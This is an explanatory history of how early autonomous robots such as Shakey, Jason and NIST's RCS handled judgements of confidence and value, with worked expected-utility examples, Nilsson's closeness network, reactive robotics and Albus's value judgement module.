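# Confidence and value in autonomous machines, from early robot planning to deferring to a human

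## Early autonomous machines and the two judgements they had to make

An autonomous machine carries out a task without a person directing every step. In the 1960s a few American laboratories began to connect cameras, wheels and mechanical arms to digital computers, and to write programs that would choose the machine's actions based on what its sensors detected. In *Intelligent robots*, an article for the trade magazine *Electronics*, Maguire and Arnold (1967) knew of only three such projects in the United States, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and Stanford University. They had also heard hints of others, under commercial cover, for government and military agencies.

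An autonomous machine has to make two kinds of judgement. It has to judge confidence, meaning how far to trust its sensors and how likely a plan is to work, and value, meaning how good or bad each possible result would be. A person crossing an icy road makes both judgements at once and rarely notices that they are separate, but a programmer has to write them down separately or leave one out.

### What "autonomous" meant

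SRI's work began with a proposal to the US Department of Defense. Nilsson (1964), in *Research in Intelligent Automata (Phase I)*, defined an "intelligent automaton" as a machine that acceptably performs tasks that normally need more or less continuous human control. He sorted tasks by difficulty. Machines of the day could already fly a drone on a preset course or play checkers, and he left company management and poetry to later generations. The programme aimed at tasks of intermediate difficulty, such as operating unmanned vehicles for submarine patrol or moon exploration, and controlling a whole city's traffic. He argued that events in these settings would be too complex or unpredictable for a human "boss" to work out the right actions beforehand. The human experimenter would still set the goal, but the machine would have to find its own intermediate steps.

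Ambitions shrank once people started building. Charles Rosen, one of the engineers on the SRI machine, told Maguire and Arnold that he wanted a "somewhat autonomous" device that "trots around and does simple tasks". His example of an advanced task was carrying a waste basket from room K-20 to room K-60. Three years later, in *An Experimental Mobile Automaton*, Rosen (1970) described autonomy as a division of labour that could shift over time. A person would first break a large job, such as exploring the ground around a spacecraft, into simpler tasks. The machine would do each task alone, and the person would check the result and issue the next one. As its perception and planning improved, the machine would take over more of the work of checking results and dividing jobs into tasks.

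By the early 1990s some designers wanted more than this. A vehicle on a battlefield, in the deep sea or on a distant planet may have no good radio link. Engineers at the US standards institute concluded that such a vehicle would need to make its own value judgements. A human operator could still make them for vehicles working nearby.

### Shakey, Jason and RCS

Histories of the subject often mention three systems from these years. One was Shakey, a battery-powered cart at SRI with a television camera, an optical range finder and whisker-like touch sensors. A computer in another room controlled it by radio. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's technical reports, dates the work to 1966–1972 and describes two complete versions, finished in 1969 and 1971. The Computer History Museum's *Shakey* calls it the first mobile robot to reason about its actions.

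Jason was a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, with an onboard microprocessor. In *Decision Analysis for an Experimental Robot with Unreliable Sensors*, Coles (1975) used it to compare the expected cost of acting at once with that of gathering information first.

The Real-time Control System (RCS) is a scheme for organising a machine's control software into a stack of levels. It came from the US National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where an early version guided a robot arm in the mid-1970s. Later versions ran machine tools and undersea vehicles, and the 1990s version added a separate module for value judgements. *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (Albus, 1991) proposes a model of such a stack in which each level reacts about ten times more slowly than the one below and plans about ten times further ahead.

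The SRI robot worked in a controlled environment. Its builders painted the boxes and wedges plain red, grey or white, chose floor tiles without visible markings, and used even overhead lighting to remove shadows. They kept the hardware simple because they thought the hard problem was the programs that direct the machine.

### One command, from sensors to executive

Rosen's most difficult demonstration with the first Shakey shows where the robot has to make the two judgements. The experimenter types a command in simple English telling it to push the box off the platform. The platform is too high for the robot to climb, but there is a ramp somewhere in the room.

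A translation program turns the English into a statement in formal logic, and the robot looks around. Its camera sends back a picture of 240 lines in 16 shades of grey. Its range finder works from 3 to 30 feet with an accuracy of roughly 10 percent, so a ramp measured at 20 feet may be anywhere between 18 and 22 feet away. The robot's first judgement is how confident to be that the shape in the picture is a ramp and that the measured distance is right. It must also judge how confident to be about its own position, which Shakey tracks by counting the steps of its wheel motors. When a wheel slips, the cart moves less far than the count implies.

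Sensor readings go into the world model, the machine's stored description of itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. The first Shakey had several world models at once. One was a grid that marked each part of the floor as empty, occupied or unknown, with no entry for "probably empty". Another listed objects with their sizes and locations, and a third was a set of logical statements for the planning program. Raphael (1972), in *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute*, recalled that the models came to disagree and that keeping track of the differences soon became intractable. The machine therefore also has to judge how confident it can be that its stored description still matches the room.

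The planner then works out a course of action from the world model and the goal. Shakey's planner started with general statements about what a ramp is for and derived a plan to find the ramp, push it against the platform, drive up it, and push the box over the edge. Each step may fail, so the machine should estimate how likely the whole plan is to succeed.

The command also calls for a judgement of value, because it specifies only where the box should end up, not whether the box may break or how bad it would be for the robot to follow it over the edge. The first planner was a theorem prover. It searched for a logical proof that a state with the box on the floor could be reached, and took the plan from that proof. Since a proof either exists or doesn't, the planner treated a plan that endangered the robot as equal to one that kept it safe, unless someone had written the danger into the statements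 or the goal.

The last program in the chain is the executive, which carries out the plan and decides when to act, check, replan or stop. In the first Shakey it was trivial code that turned the plan into motor commands and ran them in order without checking the results. Rosen admitted that the robot "quite often" failed at the ramp task, and he blamed slipping wheels, poor pushing and errors in the recorded positions of objects. The second Shakey had a better executive, PLANEX, which checked after each step that the step had worked and that the next one was still needed. If the plan was going wrong, PLANEX could reorder the steps, call the planner again, or give up and ask a person at the teletype for help. That last option is an early form of deferral, which means handing a decision to a person, or asking one for help, instead of acting alone.

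Early autonomous machines needed judgements of confidence about whether a step had worked, and judgements of value about whether the goal deserved another attempt or a person's time. In practice, the programmer had settled most of the value questions in advance. Shakey's bump sensors are a small example. When a whisker touched something, circuits on the cart cut the motors and put on the brakes, which protected both the robot and whatever it had hit. But pushing a box means touching it, so the main computer could override the stop when the plan called for contact. The programmer had thus ranked finishing the push above avoiding the collision.

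### Confidence, value, cost, risk and utility

Confidence is the degree of belief, often a number from 0 to 1, that a system attaches to a reading, a belief or the success of a plan. Marvin Minsky, whose MIT robot used a camera and an arm to stack blocks, was an early user of the word. He told Maguire and Arnold that "the whole system is built around confidence levels for hypotheses", where a hypothesis might be that a partly hidden shape is a block. The number can be wrong, as when a system attaches 0.9 to claims that turn out true only half the time.

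Value is how good or bad a state, goal or outcome is by the standard the system has been given. Cost is the value an action uses up, such as time, battery charge or wear. Risk combines the chance of a bad outcome with how bad that outcome would be, so it needs both judgements.

Suppose a robot comes to a bridge and has excellent evidence that the bridge is so weak that one crossing in ten would end in a fall. Inspecting the planks further won't settle how much a fall matters. It may matter little if the robot is cheap and the drop is short, and a great deal if the robot is carrying medicine or people are walking underneath. Nilsson's proposal includes a similar case, in which a vehicle has to cross a ditch to reach an object. He suggested that the vehicle might learn how far it could safely tilt by tipping over once. From the fall alone, it could learn the angle at which it tips over, but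 not that tipping over is bad. The designers have to supply that judgement, or some other standard from which it follows.

To weigh such things against each other, a program needs the values on a common scale. Utility is value put on a single numerical scale so that outcomes can be weighed by their probabilities. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*:

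EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the machine takes action *a*, U(*o*) is the utility of that outcome, and Σ means "add up over all outcomes". The rule is to pick the action with the highest total.

At the bridge, crossing has two outcomes. Let arriving quickly have a utility of 100 and falling a utility of −500. The probability that the bridge holds is 0.9, which gives

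EU(cross) = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−500) = 90 − 50 = 40

A long detour gets the robot there for certain, but the delay reduces the utility of arriving from 100 to 60. This is still better than the expected utility of crossing the bridge, so the robot should go round. If the robot is cheap and the drop is short, a fall might have a utility of only −100. Crossing then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, so the robot should cross. The decision changes because a fall is less bad, while the robot's confidence stays the same.

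The same arithmetic gives the confidence needed to cross. With a fall valued at −500, crossing beats the detour only if the probability that the bridge holds is above about 0.93. That threshold drops to 0.8 if a fall is valued at −100. A fixed rule such as "act when 90 percent confident" therefore depends on an unstated assumption about what is at stake.

A designer can easily mix the two judgements without intending to. Nilsson's 1964 design came close to this in how it chose actions. The machine would predict the state each available action would lead to, then pick the action whose predicted state was "closest" to the current sub-goal. To measure closeness, he proposed an electrical network with one wire for each state. Each time the machine passed from one state to another, the conductance between their two wires would increase slightly. To compare a predicted state with the sub-goal,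 the machine would put a voltage across their wires and measure the current. If even the highest current fell below a threshold, the machine might act at random, because it had too little experience to make a reasonable guess.

The current rises with the number of times the machine has made the trip, which is evidence that the route works, and falls with the number of steps, which is closer to a measure of effort. Suppose that each passage adds one unit of conductance. A direct route that the machine has taken twice has a conductance of 2. A route of two steps, each taken four times, also has a conductance of 2, by the usual rule for conductances in series. A short route with little testing and a longer one with more testing would therefore count as equally close, and the current alone would not be enough to tell them apart. Nilsson warned that this measure of closeness might not be the desirable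 one.

### Timeline, 1964–1991

- 1964: Nilsson proposes a three-year first phase of research on automata that receive a goal from a person and generate sub-goals for themselves.
- 1967: Maguire and Arnold publish their survey of American robot projects, with the remarks by Minsky and Rosen.
- 1970: Rosen describes the first complete Shakey, including the ramp task and its failures.
- 1972: Raphael describes the second Shakey, whose world model includes an estimate of the error in the robot's own position.
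- 1975: Coles reports the application of decision analysis to Jason at Berkeley.
- 1984: Nilsson reprints the main parts of the Shakey reports for a new generation of robot builders.
- 1991: Albus publishes his theory of intelligence in an engineering journal, and NIST (1991) attaches the paper to a technical report on a new machine-tool controller for the US Air Force.

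## Why robot planners could not take confidence and value for granted

A chess program has an exact record of where every piece stands. It can try out moves in its memory for as long as the clock allows, and nothing on the board changes in the meantime. Joseph Becker, in a 1972 report for NASA, contrasted chess with the situation of a robot and named four characteristics of the robot's world: richness of information, uncertainty, interaction and commitment. Together they support an argument that a robot must weigh how sure it is against what is at stake. It goes roughly like this:

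1. The world holds more than any world model can, so the model leaves things out.
2. Sensors and motors make errors, so some of what the model does contain is wrong.
3. A robot can usually reduce its ignorance only by acting, and acting to find something out has costs and risks of its own.
4. Some actions are irreversible, so the robot can't count on correcting every mistake afterwards.
5. Sooner or later, then, the robot will face an irreversible action without being sure of the result. Whether it should go ahead depends on how likely the bad results are and on how bad they would be.

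SRI's 1964 proposal did not separate robots from chess in this way. Nilsson grouped a machine that learns championship chess with submarine patrol vessels and moon robots. He thought all of these tasks involved far too many courses of action to examine one by one, and that the remedy was to break the goal into sub-goals. But this difficulty comes from a shortage of computing power. With unlimited computing time, a program could work out the best move in any chess position, but a patrol vessel's program still could not work out what lies behind the next headland.

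### More in the world than in the model

A chess position fits into a short line of text, but a room does not, so a designer has to decide which facts about it are worth storing. NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1980), the report of a study group under the astronomer Carl Sagan, illustrates this with a camera picture that a machine should reduce to "a hill with a tree on top with cattle grazing". An engineer could build a detector for that exact scene, but there are countless others, and no obvious reason to start with this one. The group answered that a good description depends on the machine's goals. The machine has to notice colours if they matter to the task, and judge distances accurately if those matter.

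So somebody has to make a value judgement before there is a world model. Nilsson encountered the same problem, which he called selective attention. His pattern recogniser was supposed to concentrate on whichever part of the incoming information was most important at the time, using criteria from "some logical process elsewhere in the automaton". He then specified subsystems for recognising states, remembering action sequences, predicting results and comparing states with the sub-goal, but none of them clearly decides what is important.

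The facts that do get into the model may be wrong, or may become wrong later. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, concluded that a robot whose software cannot fully model its surroundings must monitor whether its plan is working. He distinguished the external world from the robot's internal model of it, and an action from the robot's description of that action. In chess, a move always matches its description, such as "knight to f3". A robot's plan may include "push the box two feet north", but if the robot touches the box off centre, the push may turn it sideways, and the plan can fail even if the planner's reasoning was sound.

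Even small position errors can be enough to make a robot fail at a task. The NASA group pointed out that a robot arm that controls only its position can't insert a fastener into a tight hole, or even turn a crank. A crank's handle moves along a fixed circle, and if the arm follows a slightly different one, the arm and the handle pull against each other until something jams or breaks.

An example from Nilsson shows how a designer's task gets harder the less the designer knows. An unmanned vehicle has to reach a destination on the far side of a stream. If the stream has one known ford, the designer can program the vehicle to take the most efficient path to the ford and then continue to the destination. If the ford's position is unknown, finding it becomes another sub-goal. If the ford moves from time to time, Nilsson suggested that the vehicle should build a model of the terrain and plan its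 routes on the model, so that it would not have to explore the ground again on every trip. It would keep using a route until that route failed.

That last step leaves both judgements implicit. The vehicle finds out that the ford has moved only when it drives into the water. If the water is a few inches too deep, the vehicle has to take a detour, but if it is deep enough to flood the motors, the mission is over. A more careful vehicle would stop at the bank and check whenever its information was getting old. To decide when checking is worth the delay, it would need to estimate how likely the ford is to have moved since the last crossing, and it would need some standard for how bad a flooded motor is. Nilsson's example assigns a cost to each path but not to errors about the path.

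### Looking is also an action

Becker argued that when a robot is in doubt, gathering more information before deciding is itself an action, with risks like any other. A chess player who studies the board for another minute loses only that minute, but a robot that needs a better view has to turn its camera, drive somewhere or touch something, which uses battery charge and may change the situation it is trying to observe.

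Nilsson proposed an experiment that illustrates this point, though he used it for another purpose. A vehicle leaves its home base, finds an object by its colour or shape, and reports an unknown fact about it, such as its height. The ground is uneven, and obstacles may hide the object. Nilsson expected the vehicle to learn from experience that moving to higher ground usually brings a lost object back into view, and to form a new sub-goal: "when in doubt, climb upward for a better view".

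This rule makes sense on gentle ground, but the same experiment includes slopes that can tip the vehicle over, so climbing may be its most dangerous action. Nilsson also mentioned a harder version in which the object can sense the vehicle and take countermeasures, so climbing a hill may give the vehicle away. Whether it should climb depends on how much the view would help, how steep the hill is, and what happens if the object notices it.

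The robot also cannot always settle that question by looking first, because looking is an action too. If it had to check that every look was safe before taking it, it could never begin. At some point it has to act on the beliefs it already has, so it matters how reliable those beliefs are.

The problem is acute for a planetary rover. The NASA group considered a Mars rover that would steer by a laser range finder alone. The instrument has a short range and takes few samples, so the rover would have to drive on to find out what lay ahead. The group thought the rover would probably reach a dead end eventually and either be unable to back out or waste a great deal of time escaping. It recommended stereo vision from several positions, so that the rover could judge distant ground and steer by landmarks. With better sensors, the rover has to choose a route with incomplete knowledge of the ground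 ahead less often, but it still has to do so sometimes.

### Irreversible actions

Mistakes matter much less when a machine can try again. Suppose an attempt to pick up a block works nine times out of ten, a failure does no harm, and one attempt doesn't affect the next. The robot then succeeds within two attempts with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. If a failure sends the block down a shaft, there is no second attempt and the probability stays at 0.9. The robot is equally confident in its grip in both cases, but it has far more reason to check before lifting when a failure would lose the block.

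Much of the early progress in artificial intelligence came from cases where mistakes were harmless. The NASA report recommends debugging for both robot control and programming, because producing a flawed solution with little effort and then fixing its errors is often more efficient than insisting on a perfect solution from the start. This is good advice in a laboratory, where someone can undo a robot's mistake, for example by putting a block back on the table.

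The same report also describes machines that get only one chance. A radio signal takes between nine and forty minutes to travel to Mars and back, so instructions from Earth may arrive too late to prevent a catastrophe. The Viking landers therefore had to monitor and adjust their own angle of attack, parachute deployment and rocket firing as they descended through the atmosphere.

The action selector in the 1964 proposal was better suited to a laboratory. Its predictions were single best guesses. In Nilsson's account of a robot kicking a ball, the robot has to learn the most probable consequences of its actions. If a bridge holds nine times out of ten, the most probable consequence is a safe crossing, and a machine that considers only that consequence will cross whether a fall would scratch its paint or kill someone. The machine might also act at random when it lacked experience, which is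 a low-risk way to learn in an arena with low walls. On a steep slope, though, it should be most careful when it has the least experience.

A designer could avoid some of this by forbidding anything dangerous, but a rover that refuses all difficult ground won't reach some of the places its scientists want to study. The NASA group discussed a rover that could lower its body and centre of gravity as it came close to tipping, so that it could cross terrain that would normally be unsafe. The designers of such a rover want it to accept a risk when the site is worth it.

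NASA had to make the same choice about whole missions. People at the agency told the study group that NASA "cannot take chances", since any failure might endanger the whole space programme. The group thought this attitude had been sound for Apollo, when human lives depended on the equipment, but probably wasn't for smaller, cheaper missions without a crew, where less was at stake. It suggested that a mission with one central computer and one manipulator might be ten times cheaper than one with many special systems, though losing either one could end the mission.

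### What the research programmes put first

If the argument is right, confidence and value are core problems because every robot needs some answer to them. Researchers at the time may not have seen them that way. The programmes' written plans are better evidence of what the researchers thought than later recollections, and that evidence is mixed.

Nilsson's proposal names three key research areas: adaptive pattern recognition, the autonomous generation of sub-goals and actions, and implementation in hardware and software. Neither confidence nor value is a heading, though the headings arguably cover them, since recognising a pattern involves judging evidence and choosing a sub-goal involves ranking outcomes. The design partly supports this reading. It calls for "least costly" paths, separates action sequences that experience has shown to be reliable from what Nilsson called "inspired guesses",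 and uses a network of conductances to rank predicted states.

But Nilsson did not single out confidence or value as a subject for research, although both were working parts of the design. Under pattern recognition, he asked how a machine could learn its own rules for classifying what it senses, cope with the large amount of data, and direct its attention. He did not ask how far the machine should trust its classifications. Under sub-goals, he asked how the machine could find useful intermediate steps that its designer had not foreseen. The proposal does not discuss how the machine should weigh the goal it was given against damage to itself or to anything else.

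He added that his list might well omit crucial areas, and that work on the listed problems would bring these to light. Confidence came to light in more or less this way. By 1971 SRI had a robot that often failed at its tasks for reasons its planner had no information about, and Munson devoted a whole paper to monitoring plans in an uncertain environment. He used a single formalism for a robot's functions in such an environment to analyse both SRI's current work and an imaginary "ultimate" rational robot that would serve as a benchmark.

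Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, in *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (1972), described earlier work in the field as centred on simple plans, in which one robot carries out a fixed sequence of actions to reach one goal in an environment that doesn't otherwise change. Under those simplifications, a robot has little need to judge how confident to be or what a goal is worth. It has no other goal to weigh against the one it was given, and its world model goes out of date only through its own actions. The paper proposed relaxing these conditions.

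The NASA study group worked eight years later, and its members knew the subject well. They included Minsky, Peter Hart of SRI, and James Albus, who later gave value judgement its own module in a control architecture. The group's introductory survey of machine intelligence covers eight fields, from robotics and perception to theorem proving, but not decision-making under uncertainty. Its final recommendations list thirteen problem areas for research and development, including manipulators, legged locomotion, vision, computer architecture, software tools and the testing of memory chips in space. The group singled out computer vision as probably the hardest robotics problem and the most deserving of money.

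Two of the thirteen areas come close to the subject of confidence and value: "control and reasoning systems" for rovers, which the list doesn't explain further, and the analysis of spacecraft crises. When something goes wrong on a mission, a few tired people have to consider a great many possible failures. The group recommended programs that would check these systematically and assign them probabilities, much as existing programs did in medical diagnosis. This was a clear request for numerical confidence, but it came from mission control and would have helped people on the ground decide what had broken. The group made no similar recommendation about value, such as a method for deciding which instrument to sacrifice to save the rest.

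Planners kept running into problems of confidence and value in their designs, but the early plans don't show that they saw either as a core research problem, at least not under those names. By the early 1970s, some planners had begun to study uncertainty in its own right. Value got less attention, probably because the experimenter chose the goal and failures in the laboratory did little harm.

### The case for reacting instead of weighing

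Perhaps the early programmes were right not to make these problems central. Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that detailed internal models mostly get in the way, and that a robot does better to use the world as its own model. His robots had layers of simple behaviour that ran at the same time, each linking sensors to motors fairly directly. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The robots had no central world model to keep up to date and no planner to calculate which outcome was best.

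This is a serious challenge to the first two premises of the argument. A robot without a map can't be misled by an old one. If a person steps in front of it, the sensors register an obstacle and the robot turns, without estimating how likely that was to happen. Industrial assembly is also good evidence for this view. The NASA report describes how researchers in the 1960s gave robot arms force sensors, so that an arm could feel its way as it put a bearing together. Soon afterwards, the Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts did similar work with a carefully arranged springy mount instead of sensors. When a part meets the edge of a hole slightly off centre, the mount corrects the error by giving way so that the part slides in.

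Such machines still depend on judgments of value, but the designer makes them in advance and builds them in. When Brooks decided which layer could override which, he ranked one behaviour above another, just as Shakey's programmers ranked finishing a push above the stop signal from its whiskers. This is often the best approach. A robot vacuum cleaner with a sensor that stops it at the top of the stairs can avoid falling without calculating expected utility.

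The argument at the start of this section shows that somebody has to weigh confidence against stakes, but not that the machine has to do it or that the weighing has to be numerical. The case for having the machine do it depends on whether the designer can foresee the choices. With one staircase and one obvious danger, a fixed reaction is enough. But suppose a robot is carrying medicine, its battery is low, the bridge ahead looks weak and the detour would take an hour. A fixed reaction to weak bridges would ignore the medicine and the battery. A designer could add rules for those, but the combinations multiply quickly. Nilsson's programme was meant for tasks like this, which designers could not foresee.

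Irreversible choices also limit how far the world can serve as its own model. A robot can sense the present state of a bridge, but it can't sense a fall until the fall happens. To take a fall into account beforehand, it needs some representation of an event that it has never sensed and should avoid, even if that is only a warning that a designer wrote in.

The two approaches may suit different distances. The NASA group wanted a Mars rover to react almost instantly to pitch and roll, detect impassable barriers 5 to 100 metres ahead, and choose low-energy routes through valleys and between hills 100 metres to a kilometre ahead. Brooks's methods suit the reaction to pitch and roll very well. They help less with choosing a valley, because the rover's sensors may not detect a bad choice until the rover lacks the energy to drive back.

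## How a machine can rank goals and outcomes

A rover that has to choose between two valleys needs some way of scoring them. Engineers have used the word "value" for at least four different scores, and a robot carrying medicine to a clinic across a river may need all of them:

- Nearness is how close a situation is to a goal that the robot already has. The middle of the bridge is nearer to the clinic than the depot is.
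- Priority ranks one goal against another. If the battery is low, the robot has to put either recharging or the delivery first.
- Cost and risk belong to an action. Crossing the bridge uses up charge and may end in a fall.
- Worth is whether the goal deserves pursuing at all. If the patient has already moved to another clinic, a fast and safe delivery achieves nothing.

A good score on one measure can hide a bad score on another. A robot halfway across a weak bridge is very near its goal but in serious danger, and a program that measures only nearness will rate its position highly.

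### Nearness as an electric current

SRI's 1964 proposal contains a detailed method for scoring nearness. Nilsson divided the machine into two levels. The upper level, the "cognitor", breaks the main goal set by the human experimenter into sub-goals. The lower level, the "actor", finds actions that reach each sub-goal. Each sub-goal is a state, a set of sensor readings that the machine treats as one situation, such as "touching a wall" or "trapped in a pit".

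Suppose the machine can see a ball, and the cognitor sets the sub-goal of having the ball close by. The actor then works through these steps:

1. It uses a trained pattern recogniser to work out which state it is in.
2. It searches its memory for a sequence of actions that has reliably led from this state to the sub-goal. If it finds one, it performs the sequence.
3. If it finds none, it predicts the result of each available action. Every action has its own predictor, a trained device that takes in the current sensor readings and puts out the readings to expect one moment later. The pattern recogniser then assigns each prediction to a state.
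4. It searches its memory again, this time for a reliable sequence that starts from one of the predicted states. If it finds one, it takes the action that leads to that state.
5. Otherwise, it measures how close each predicted state is to the sub-goal and takes the action with the highest score.
6. If even the highest score falls below a preset threshold, it acts at random.

In the ball example, Nilsson expected an experienced machine to drive forward. It would predict that driving forward makes the ball look larger, while other actions leave it the same size, make it look smaller or put it out of view. Based on its past approaches to balls, the machine would rank "larger ball" as the closest of these states to the sub-goal.

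When the machine's memory holds a reliable sequence, the machine repeats it out of habit. It needs to guess at a ranking only when it has little experience to go on. Nilsson thought this kind of guessing was fundamental to intelligent behaviour.

The closeness score comes from his electrical network, in which every trip between two states adds conductance between their wires. He took the idea from J. H. Andreae, who had presented a learning machine called STELLA in 1963. Two rules from circuit theory determine the score. Two conductances in a chain combine to their product divided by their sum, and the conductances of separate routes add.

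Suppose each trip adds one unit. The machine has travelled from state A to state B 4 times, from B to the goal 4 times, and from A straight to the goal once. The closeness of A to the goal is then:

- through B: (4 × 4) / (4 + 4) = 2
- direct: 1
- total: 2 + 1 = 3

Another action would lead to state C, whose only connection to the goal is 2 direct trips, so C scores 2. The machine takes the action that leads to A. If the designer had set the threshold at 4, neither state would pass and the machine would act at random, even though it has reached the goal from both.

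The network can combine experience from separate occasions. If the machine went from A to B on Monday and from B to the goal on Tuesday, current can flow from A to the goal, even though the machine has never made the whole journey. A memory that stored only complete journeys would not contain this route.

### Why closeness can lead into a pit

Current flows equally well in both directions along a wire, but many of a robot's actions work in only one. Suppose the machine has fallen from a ledge into a pit five times, and a person has had to lift it out each time. Its sub-goal is now to stand on the ledge. One available action leads into the pit, and another leads to a path from which the machine has reached the ledge twice. The network records five trips between the ledge and the pit but not their direction, so the pit scores 5, the path scores 2, and the machine drives into the pit.

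A program could fix this by keeping separate counts of trips from the ledge to the pit and from the pit to the ledge. The pit's score would then be zero.

Danger is harder to add. A vehicle might drive through a ditch safely nine times and tip over on the tenth. The nine crossings add 9 units between "in the ditch" and "on the far side". The accident adds 1 unit between "in the ditch" and "lying on its side", without weakening the other link. The ditch therefore scores 9, while a safe detour the vehicle has used only three times scores 3. These scores would be the same whether the accident had scratched the paint or destroyed the camera.

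Nilsson expected the vehicle to look for a safe indirect path once it had learned how far it could tilt. But the closeness comparison uses only the predicted states and the sub-goal, so what the vehicle learned about tilting can't lower the ditch's score. A list of forbidden states would keep the vehicle out of the ditch, but it would treat every danger on the list as equally bad.

The scores also tend to reinforce themselves, because the machine favours routes it has travelled often, and choosing one adds another trip. It acts at random only when every score is below the threshold, so once it finds a mediocre route that meets the threshold, it may never discover a better one.

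These faults would probably do little harm in a laboratory arena, and Nilsson offered the scheme only as a starting point for research. The planner that SRI later built for Shakey searched for logical proofs instead.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, later found a safer use for nearness. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a technique that Ng and colleagues published in 1999. The designer keeps the original reward R and adds a hint based on a "potential" Φ, which can be any score for states, including closeness to the goal:

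R′(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here the machine takes action *a* in state *s* and arrives in state *s′*. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less a reward counts when it comes one step later. Any behaviour that is best under the new reward R′ is also best under the original reward R.

In the pit example, suppose γ is 1 and the designer sets a penalty of 500 for falling into the pit. The machine's current position has a closeness of 1. Driving into the pit earns −500 + 5 − 1 = −496, and driving to the path earns 0 + 2 − 1 = 1. The closeness score still favors the pit, but the penalty far outweighs it. The hints also cancel out over a round trip, so the machine can't collect reward by driving in circles.

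This technique works because it keeps nearness separate from penalties, but it can't add a penalty that the designer forgot. If R doesn't penalise the pit, the best behaviour under R′ may still go through it.

### Albus's value judgement module

James Albus gave cost, risk and priority a module of their own. In his 1991 model, every node of the control system has four modules. One processes sensor data, one maintains the world model, one plans and carries out tasks, and one makes value judgements. Albus described the last of these with a short formula:

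E = V(S)

The function V takes S, a list of numbers describing the situation, including the machine's own state, and returns E, a list of scores. Most of the inputs come from the world model or from processed sensor data, and describe tasks, objects, events and regions of space. *A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Systems Design* (Albus, 1994) lists several others, including a sensor's signal-to-noise ratio, the gap between sensor readings and the world model's predictions, the degree of success in reaching a goal, and signals of reward or punishment.

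Albus suggested computing V as a weighted sum of the inputs, after adding to each input *k* times its rate of change. Suppose one input is battery charge, with a weight of 1 and *k* set to 2. A steady charge of 40 percent contributes 40 to the sum. If the charge is falling by 5 points a minute, it contributes 40 − 2 × 5 = 30, and if it is rising at the same rate, it contributes 50. Two robots with the same charge can therefore get different evaluations, which makes sense if one of them is about to run out.

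Some scores in E estimate the cost, benefit and risk of an action or plan. Priorities estimate importance, and determine what the planner does first and how much effort, cost and risk it accepts for each task. "Drives" estimate need, such as how much fuel is left or how much pressure has built up in a boiler. Other scores label objects and places as good or bad, attractive or repulsive. The module can lay these over a map so that a path planner can steer around dangerous areas.

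In Albus's machine shop example, the stored record of a part lists its sunk cost, its value at completion and its due date. A controller could use this record to take more care with a nearly finished part than with a bare block of metal.

The planner uses the scores in a loop. It proposes a plan, the world model predicts the result, and the value judgement module evaluates the prediction. The planner then tries another plan or chooses the best one so far. Like the 1964 scheme, this method predicts results, scores them and picks the highest. But Nilsson's actor predicts only one action ahead and scores only closeness, while Albus's planners evaluate plans of about ten steps and can score the damage along the way. A plan that goes through a pit would get a low score, provided that someone had assigned a penalty to falling.

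### How the module directs attention

In *The NIST Real-Time Control System (RCS)*, Albus also assigned the calculation of confidence to the value judgement module, based on the gap between observed and predicted input. The world model constantly predicts what the sensors should detect. Confidence in a part of the model goes up when its prediction matches the observation and down when it doesn't. Confidence in an observation can depend on how noisy the sensor's signal is.

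Scores for uncertainty and importance help the machine decide where to point its sensors. If the sensors pick up an object that matches nothing in the world model, the machine can create an "unidentified" entry for it and make identifying it a new goal, unless other tasks have a higher priority. The machine can also use the scores to manage its memory, keeping a record of important events and deleting trivial ones.

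Albus's rule for learning about an object's attributes shows how confidence and value can work together:

learning rate = K_s × (1 − K_m) × importance

K_s is confidence in the sensor's observation and K_m is confidence in the world model's prediction, both from 0 to 1. The learning rate is K_s × (1 − K_m) × importance, so the machine learns fastest when it has good evidence about something important that it doesn't know. Suppose a rover is measuring the slope of the ground ahead, which has an importance of 10. If confidence is high in the sensor (0.9) and low in the model (0.2), the learning rate is 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2. If confidence in the model is also 0.9, the rate drops to 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9. For the colour of the gravel, with an importance of 1, the confidence values from the first case give a rate of 0.72.

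This rule keeps confidence and importance as separate factors, so an engineer can see what each one does. That is harder elsewhere in the design, because the module outputs labels such as "certain" and "improbable" alongside labels such as "good" and "bad". In a military example from 1994, Albus wrote that friendly vehicles usually carried transponders, and that a system often assumed anything else was a "foe", to be attacked or avoided. But a missing signal is evidence about what the vehicle is, not about how bad it would be to attack it. It might be a friendly vehicle with a broken transponder, or a farmer's truck, and the label "foe" hides both that doubt and the harm a mistaken attack would do. Albus's design would let a programmer attach a confidence score to the label, but the planner would also need a rule for combining that score with the stakes.

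### What NIST built and what it only proposed

Most of the RCS machines that NIST and its partners built did not have this module. As Albus recounted in 1994, the first version, for the robot arm, combined commands with sensor feedback. The second version ran machine tools in a research factory. Engineers defined eight levels of control for it, from single motors to the whole facility, and built six. The third version introduced the world model and an interface for human operators.

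The value judgement module was introduced only in the fourth version, RCS-4, which was still under development in 1994. NIST planned to keep using RCS-3 for manufacturing, construction and remotely operated machines working nearby. Albus explained that in those uses, value judgements were often implicit in the planning programs or came from the operators. At one workstation that removed rough edges from metal parts, a person did some of the control hierarchy's tasks, such as fixing the parts in place.

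| Design | Nearness to the goal | Priority among goals | Cost and risk | Worth of the main goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRI's closeness network (suggested in 1964) | Computes it from past trips | No score | No score | The experimenter decides |
| RCS-3 (in use by 1994) | Measures the gap between the present situation and the plan | Arrives with the command or from an operator | Often implicit in the planning programs or the operator's input | People decide |
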